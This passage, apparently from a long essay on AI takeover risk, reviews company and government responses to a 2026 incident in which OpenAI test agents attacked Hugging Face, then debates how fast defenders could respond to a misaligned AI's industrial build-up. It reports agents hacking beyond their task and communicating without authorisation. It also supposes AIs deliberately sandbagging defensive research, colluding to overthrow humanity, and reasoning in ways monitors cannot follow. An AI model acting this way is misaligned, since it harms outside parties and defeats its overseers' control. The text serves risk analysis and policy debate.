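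Both readings fit the facts, since OpenAI's security was weak and its agents also did things they recognised as wrong. If the main problem is poor security, companies need better-isolated test environments. That would not be enough if the problem is also what the models are willing to do, because the same models will later work in places where they need access to the outside world.

### What companies changed

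OpenAI and Hugging Face made several changes that clearly follow from the incident. Other changes came earlier or had several causes.

| Change | Date in 2026 | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocked the test and shut down the model that led the attack | 20–25 July | the incident |
| Hugging Face arranged for severe alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week | July | the incident, which began on a Saturday |
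| Anthropic searched its records, paused its cyber tests and added monitoring that can stop a test in progress | from 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own findings |
| OpenAI tightened its monitoring, isolation and alignment requirements | by 26 August | the incident and, separately, the abilities of its coming model, Astra |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and began a company-wide security drive | April | earlier problems and more capable models |
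| OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and records | November | several, including a White House accord |

Under the most important of OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The rule addresses the tendency Betts described to wait for evidence clear enough to justify a disruptive response.

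False alarms could still make reviewers less willing to follow the rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Reviewers at OpenAI may likewise start to dismiss warnings after pausing expensive work for ten false alarms.

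OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Responders could block the test in about a day, so that would probably have been enough warning. But hindsight favours the system here, because OpenAI developed it after learning what had gone wrong. The system also works only if people or other models can follow the reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways that people couldn't fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable solution.

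OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors have three reported causes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links them to political pressure after the summer's incidents, and quotes OpenAI as saying that they support its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also points to a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The post welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise.

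### What governments changed

Governments had changed much less by early December. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which creates no legal duties. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord also calls for companies to ensure that their models don't hack systems in unintended ways, a provision that followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

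In December the six companies accepted deadlines for these commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

If the companies meet the January date, those standards will arrive 194 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than three times the 60 days the agents spent preparing it. Governments can act faster in an emergency. But even if officials recognised the threat on the first day, a response at the accord's pace would be in time only against preparations that lasted more than six months.

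California already had a law, signed in September 2025, that required AI developers to report critical safety incidents. A state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is far from clear whether the attack triggered the reporting duties in the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state sued OpenAI, citing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

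The attack led to investigations and proposals in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and accused OpenAI of being "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The attack was only one reason for the sudden interest. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning about the industry, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

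Two members of the House cited the attack when they introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" into their models, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. But one of them also cited the government's use of export controls against two Anthropic models. President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary testing of new models in June, before the attack, so it can't have been a response.

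The Senate hearing on 30 September showed why a warning that everyone has heard may still lead to little action. Everyone at the hearing accepted that the attack had happened, but the senators disagreed about the downsides of responding. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down. Ruben Gallego replied that China's government restricts the internet so tightly that it was unlikely to let rogue agents run free in its own economy.

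### What defenders have learned to look for

Optimists reply that failures like these teach defenders what to monitor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency checked only the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material. Similarly, OpenAI now treats unauthorised communication between agents as a reason to raise the alarm.

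Governments don't always learn from such discoveries, however. The revelations about the Soviet biological programme gave them at least as good a reason to create an inspectorate for biological weapons. They negotiated over one until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the Biological Weapons Convention still had no inspectors three decades after Pasechnik defected.

Optimists also argue that large projects leave traces. A hidden factory that drew 100 megawatts would use about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. Somebody would have to buy or rent the land, and lorries would have to bring supplies. Governments could also ask the manufacturers of large transformers and advanced chipmaking machines who is on their waiting lists.

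Such traces make an AI's industrial preparations easier to see than Ukraine's drones were. They are less useful for telling what a factory is for, because legitimate factories leave the same traces. Governments could reduce this ambiguity by requiring every large data centre and robot factory to register its owner, its purpose and the AI systems that control it. An unregistered site would then stand out, as undeclared nuclear material does.

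A register would be most useful against an AI that built something in secret. It would do little against an AI that people had put in charge of a registered factory, because the owner, purpose and electricity bill would all look normal. To find the threat, inspectors would have to examine the AI itself, including its permissions and whether its reasoning matched its instructions. OpenAI had that kind of evidence in May and June, but its staff did not recognise what it meant.

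Some protections work even if nobody recognises the threat. Gaudette told the senators that in the Mexican intrusion Dragos investigated, the AI quickly tried thousands of password combinations at a water utility in Monterrey. The attempt failed because the utility had already replaced its default passwords.

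## Who gains when AI speeds up construction

Most protection has to be built, and so do most weapons, though some defensive steps, such as replacing a default password, take minutes. Building a factory today takes a year or two, and getting a large transformer takes two to four years, for attackers and defenders alike. AI could shorten these lead times, first by planning projects better and later by running the robots that carry them out.

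Faster construction can help both attacker and defender, because robots that assemble weapons can also assemble air defences and mend power stations. In a long campaign, the gains could cancel out. An attacker that destroys 5 transformers a month, each of which takes 30 months to replace, eventually keeps 150 out of service. If AI doubles the attacker's output of weapons and halves the replacement time, the attacker destroys 10 a month, each takes 15 months to replace, and 150 are still out of service.

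But the number of transformers out of service stays at 150 only if every part of the replacement process gets faster. If 6 of the 30 months are spent on contracts, permits and inspections that people don't speed up, the replacement time falls only to 18 months, and the attacker keeps 180 transformers out of service.

### How faster building shortens warning

Slow human decisions do more harm before the first strike than after it. Suppose an attacker needs 24 months to prepare and defenders recognise the threat halfway through, leaving them 12 months of warning. They need 3 months to decide on countermeasures and 8 to deploy them, so they are ready a month early. Now suppose AI halves all these times except the time taken to decide. The attacker needs 12 months, and the defenders get 6 months of warning. They still need 3 months to decide, plus 4 to deploy, so they are ready a month late.

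```
months to spare = (warning time − deployment time) ÷ speed-up − decision time
```

| Speed of everything except the decision | Preparation | Warning | Decision | Deployment | Defence is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| today's | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months | 8 months | 1 month early |
| a third faster | 18 months | 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | just in time |
| twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month late |
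| four times as fast | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months late |

A speed-up of only a third uses up the whole margin. However, if defenders need longer to deploy than their warning allows, faster building makes them less late but never gets them ready in time.

The example favours defenders because it assumes that recognition speeds up too. Faster factories don't help people with authority understand what they are seeing any sooner. If recognition still took 12 months, the attacker in the third row would be ready on the day defenders recognised the threat, and the defenders' countermeasures would be ready 7 months after that.

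Governments could make some decisions in advance. If the defenders in the third row had agreed on most of their plan beforehand and needed only 1 month to decide, they would again finish a month early. They could also let an AI decide in seconds, but that would be dangerous if that AI were the attacker or working with it.

### Forethought's account of an industrial explosion

How much time defenders lose depends on how far lead times fall. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast physical output could grow once AI can do human cognitive work. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, published the note. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth to come in three stages, though it could skip one.

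| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | people following an AI's instructions | a one-off rise of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | robots that can build more robots and factories | doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | very small machines that copy themselves | doubling in days or weeks |

The first stage could begin soonest because it needs no new robots. An AI would tell each worker how to do the job better, much as in Lee's scenario with earpieces. Forethought guesses that this would double each worker's productivity, that better management would triple output, and that the number of manual workers would double as office jobs disappeared. Together, these would increase output 12-fold, which Forethought rounds to 10. A reader doubted that so many people would move into manual work quickly. Without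 the extra workers, output would rise about sixfold, which would still cut many lead times.

Forethought estimated the doubling time for the second stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, which each year produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If they made only more buildings and machines, they could double them in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under better management might need a year or less. The second method considers a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, which pays for itself in five months. But new robots eventually need new factories, which take longer to build, so this method also gives roughly a year. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

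Growth would then accelerate, because producers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, output would be 8 times its starting level after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five years and three months. The third eightfold increase would take 9 months, compared with 36 for the first. An AI that needed a large industrial base for its attack would therefore do most of its building at the end, when defenders had the least time to react.

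The figure of days or weeks for the last stage comes from biology. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. Both animals have brains that can guide fairly complicated behaviour, though fruit flies can't do industrial work such as building a steelworks. The note originally treated these speeds as an upper bound, but one of its writers later withdrew that claim in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* because engineers might do better than evolution or might not match it.

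A bigger qualification, from the same discussion, is that the estimates assume the economy reinvests everything it makes, whereas people today consume about 80% of output. If they kept doing so, each doubling would take five times as long, or about five years instead of one.

### Why the first doubling would be the slowest

A later calculation reached a similar speed from much more detailed data. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It found that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

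These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools, so Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity output would double in about four years, then again in another two. Meanwhile, investors would bid up the price of machinery and building work.

This is mildly encouraging for defenders. If a misaligned AI had to start an industrial explosion, growth would be slowest in the first years, and a sudden shortage of machine tools would be hard to miss. But defenders could easily misread the shortage, because an ordinary investment boom would cause the same one.

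Several bottlenecks could slow things further. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that a new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Robots also need reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the world currently makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), a more technical version of the argument, Binder expects robots working around the clock to build a large factory in three to six months. A reader replied that advanced chips might be the real constraint. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not examined the question in detail. The long queue for ASML's machines is a reason to take the worry seriously.

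Energy may set a firmer limit. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a factory that runs on solar power can't copy itself faster than that. Another replied that this limit applies only to today's panels, since some living plants double in a few days on sunlight. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double about every two years at today's production costs.

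People could also refuse to build the robots. Binder thinks that would only delay an industrial explosion, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a plan from Kokotajlo's team, the United States and China negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production and put off superintelligence until 2040. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, so lead times could shrink a great deal even under a plan designed to slow AI down.

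AI would also speed up production of some products more than others. Denain and Rivière considered what could happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, with people still managing the factories. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but 100 to 200 million drones, because drones don't depend on specially built factories. An attacker that wanted drones could therefore be ready long before one that wanted a robot workforce. Defenders would gain just as much if they needed simple products such as air filters, but much less if they needed large transformers.

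### Buterin's case that defenders would speed up too

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that only one side benefits from progress in forecasts of doom. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories before its biological attack, while human defences stay much as they are now. Buterin finds this inconsistent, since medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit people's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

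The lamps would give off ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, and the sensors would detect unfamiliar viruses in the air. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, near the top of his range of perhaps 10 to 20. He thinks this reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

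In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring that down to one or fewer, so an outbreak would stop growing. Cutting it by a factor of 10 would leave 1.2 to 1.8, so the outbreak would keep growing, though far more slowly. An engineered disease might spread more easily than measles or travel by a route that filters don't block. Slower spread would still give people more time to respond during the attack.

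Buterin argues that defences that couldn't prevent all harm to people would still be worth having if they made such an attack likely to fail at least partly, because that would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. For example, an AI that thinks it has an 80% chance of getting what it wants by waiting would be tempted by an attack with a 95% chance of success, but not by one with a 60% chance. The deterrent would fail against an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon.

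He names three preconditions for defending more than a few enthusiasts:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- It doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier. He is more hopeful about the second than most security experts are. If developers have equally good tools for finding flaws, they can remove them before releasing the software. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about heavy investment. For the third, he wants people to have a loyal personal AI that checks what a more persuasive AI tells them. Politicians, officials and key company staff would need it first.

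### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, replies point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a friendly AI company could install the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doubts that there would be a friendly AI to do it. In the scenario's "race" ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has, and its Chinese rival has been racing too hard to do better. A personal AI adviser would then be no more trustworthy than the system it was supposed to check.

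He also expects power to have consolidated by then. The leading company could merge with its competitors or drive them out of business with better products, and the remaining AI systems would develop nearly all new technology. The researcher Abram Demski adds that these systems would invent the defences too. If a filter threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

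Even if a loyal AI existed, Kokotajlo thinks it would probably lose if it were six months behind, since the stronger AI could find a strategy its rival had missed or could sabotage the countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

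He concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean victory in *AI 2027*. Hardened defences might prevent a single decisive attack, but they would not be enough to win the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

The two are closer on policy than the argument suggests. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that it is dangerous to assume the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and hope it is on people's side. But he disagrees about how much defence can do alone, pointing out that society deals with murder mainly by catching murderers because it can't put everyone in body armour.

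### Whether a six-month lead would matter

Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month delay "seems fine", because both a takeover and the spread of physical infrastructure would take years. He also took this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into one project, because if several companies build powerful AI and only one makes it trustworthy, that company can still help.

The earlier example shows when Davidson is right. Suppose a misaligned AI needs 24 months to prepare an attack, and a loyal AI of equal ability appears six months after those preparations begin. If defenders then take 3 months to decide and 8 to deploy, they finish in month 17, 7 months before the attacker is ready. If AI halves the attacker's preparation time and the defenders' deployment time, but not the decision time or the six-month gap, the attacker is ready in month 12 and the defenders finish a month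 later.

Doubling times tell the same story. If two sides start with equal industries and one begins growing first, its advantage when the other begins is:

```
size of leader ÷ size of follower = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)
```

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage after a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

At the speeds Forethought and Binder expect at first, a six-month lead gives less than 50% more output than a rival. The same lead becomes far more serious as growth accelerates. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses why having twice a rival's output could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. If output doubled every six months, a six-month lead would give that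 twofold advantage. Davidson's reassurance is therefore strongest in the early years of an industrial explosion.

It also concerns industry more than ideas. Kokotajlo worries that an AI six months ahead would be cleverer and so might find a plan that needs little building. If it could use weapons and factories that people had already given it control of, slow construction would mainly hold back the defenders.

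Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether people would notice an AI holding back on defence. Davidson suggested asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and its developers could train the behaviour away. Kokotajlo expected the AI to fund many impressive projects, but not the few that would stop it. He thought some staff would become suspicious but fail to convince enough of their colleagues. The AI would then be exploiting a weakness also seen at Pearl Harbor, where people had the evidence and explained it away.

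Having several misaligned AI systems might not protect people either. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people and expose the rest, since people can use courts and contracts to make more credible promises than an AI planning to break the law. Finnveden favoured trying such deals, but doubted that people would offer enough or could tell which AI was telling the truth. Even one defector would be valuable, because it could help people recognise sooner what was happening.

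### Whether anyone would build the defences in time

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if a loyal AI exists. He had not yet read Buterin's essay when he asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where to find an AI that talks users out of delusions caused by chatbots, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down experiments that make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences ahead of the next threat.

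The record is a little better than that. Ukraine's energy companies stockpile spare parts, and the water utility in Monterrey had changed its passwords before an AI tried to guess them. But Ukraine was already at war, and changing passwords is cheap. Fitting filters and sensors in most of a country's buildings would cost far more, and voters would have to pay for it before any attack.

Faster construction lowers the cost of defences and speeds up their installation. If a country has 100 million buildings and a robot takes one day to equip each, a million robots could finish in 100 days. They could start on the day the government placed the order, but if it first spent five years debating whether the danger was real, the robots would save very little of the total time. Defences would arrive sooner if people already wanted them for other reasons, as they might want cleaner air to avoid colds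 and flu.

### What each side has to assume

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the world in which the attack would happen.

| | How many capable AI systems | Whom they serve | Who controls the factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | at least two, close in ability | at least one works for people | enough independent firms and local authorities to make and install defences |
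| Kokotajlo | one, or a few that cooperate, well ahead of the rest | none of the leading ones is loyal | the leading AI systems, with their owners' and governments' trust |
| Davidson | several, perhaps six months apart | at least one is loyal, or will side with people for a price | defenders have access to enough of them, and all sides need years to expand |
| Yudkowsky | any number | a loyal AI may exist, but nobody has it build defences early enough | whoever owns them, making what customers already want |

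Buterin's argument fails if any of his three assumptions is false. A disloyal second AI wouldn't help, and even a loyal one couldn't install filters that nobody will make for it. Kokotajlo's scenario also requires several things to go wrong together, but he argues that one mistake could cause them all, because a company that wrongly trusted its AI would use it to outcompete its rivals and run its factories.

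Governments have more influence over the factories column than over the other two, because they can't make an AI loyal by decree and may not be able to keep a second company close behind the first. They can keep some production of filters, sensors and spare parts under separate control, with its own power supply and machines that the leading AI doesn't run. Otherwise the attacker might control the factories that a loyal AI needs for its defences.
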